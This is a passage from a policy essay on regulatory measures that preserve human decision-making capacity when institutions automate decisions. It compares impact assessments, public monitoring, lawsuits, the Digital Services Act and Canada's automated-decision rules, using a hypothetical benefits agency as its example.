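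The perfect benefits agency is a harder case for Kaminski's argument. Its applicants consented, its reasoning is sound and its decisions contain no errors, so none of the three concerns clearly applies. Combining individual rights with system-level duties would leave the same gap unless the duties covered the institution's own ability to decide. The two approaches will also sometimes conflict, as Kaminski acknowledges, and a company can use one to excuse weakness in the other.

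System-level duties can also become paperwork. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found in *Working Law* (2016) that American employers responded to discrimination law by introducing policies, training and complaints offices. Judges came to treat these as signs of compliance, often without checking whether they reduced discrimination. Kommerskollegium similarly worries that the EU could achieve formal compliance on AI while leaving large-scale influence untouched. The imagined agency could truthfully report that trained employees review its decisions on request, and an official reading the report might never learn that these employees could not decide a claim themselves.

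This objection is strongest against duties that require only a document. In the TikTok Lite case, an authority could also threaten to suspend the feature, and ClientEarth could use Britain's own pollution measurements to challenge the government's plans. Even a careful assessment offers much less protection if nobody outside the agency can read, challenge or act on it.

### Which measures keep people able to decide?

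Most of these alternatives work better against other societal harms than against the loss of human control. The table includes another option, a direct duty to keep people able to decide.

| Measure | Who acts | What triggers action | Evidence so far | Does it address loss of human control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published impact assessment | Deployer, with public comments | A plan to introduce a system | Environmental assessments inform decisions but need not change them | Only if it must cover the institution's own abilities |
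| Public monitoring | Independent agency | Nothing, as it is continuous | Works for pollution, where measurement is easier | It could detect the loss but not prevent it |
| Lawsuits without individual harm | Any resident or group | A breach of procedure or of a set limit | British air quality cases forced new plans | Only if the law sets a standard for human control |
| Human rights case by an association | Association | A serious threat to people it represents | One major climate win, with uncertain effects | Probably not |
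| Platform Work Directive | Companies and workers' representatives | A planned change, a decision about a worker or a periodic evaluation | Four countries met the deadline | Partly, but only on work platforms |
| Digital Services Act assessments | Large platforms and the Commission | Each year, and before important new features | TikTok withdrew a rewards scheme | No, mainly influence on users |
| Duty to keep people able to decide | Deployer | Use of a system | Rules in a few fields, little evidence on results | Yes |

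Canada's federal government has had a version of the last measure since 2020. Before departments use a system to make or support administrative decisions, they must score its likely impact, whether or not anyone has complained. A person must make the final decision if the system scores in the top two of four impact levels. But a system that handles a routine benefit may score too low to require this, and a person who makes the final decision can still defer to the software.

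Aviation regulators have paid more attention to skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that constant use of autopilots could make pilots worse at recovering a plane in trouble, and urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. The aim was to keep them ready for when the automation failed, even though it worked well on most flights. An office could apply the same idea to benefits claims.

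If few applicants ask for a review, the agency's four employees could decide some claims themselves before seeing the software's answer. At the old caseworkers' pace, they would decide about 4,000 a year, or one claim in fifteen. They would have to compare their answers with the software's before sending them out, so that applicants did not suffer from the employees' mistakes. This would preserve some skill and give the agency an independent check on whether its software was correct.

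It would not restore the leverage that 60 caseworkers had. An agency that relied on four people for a fifteenth of its work could replace them if they refused an unlawful order, or have the software decide their cases instead. Laws such as California's ban on replacing university faculty with AI protect more of that leverage, but they cost much more because the institution must keep paying people for work that software might do equally well.
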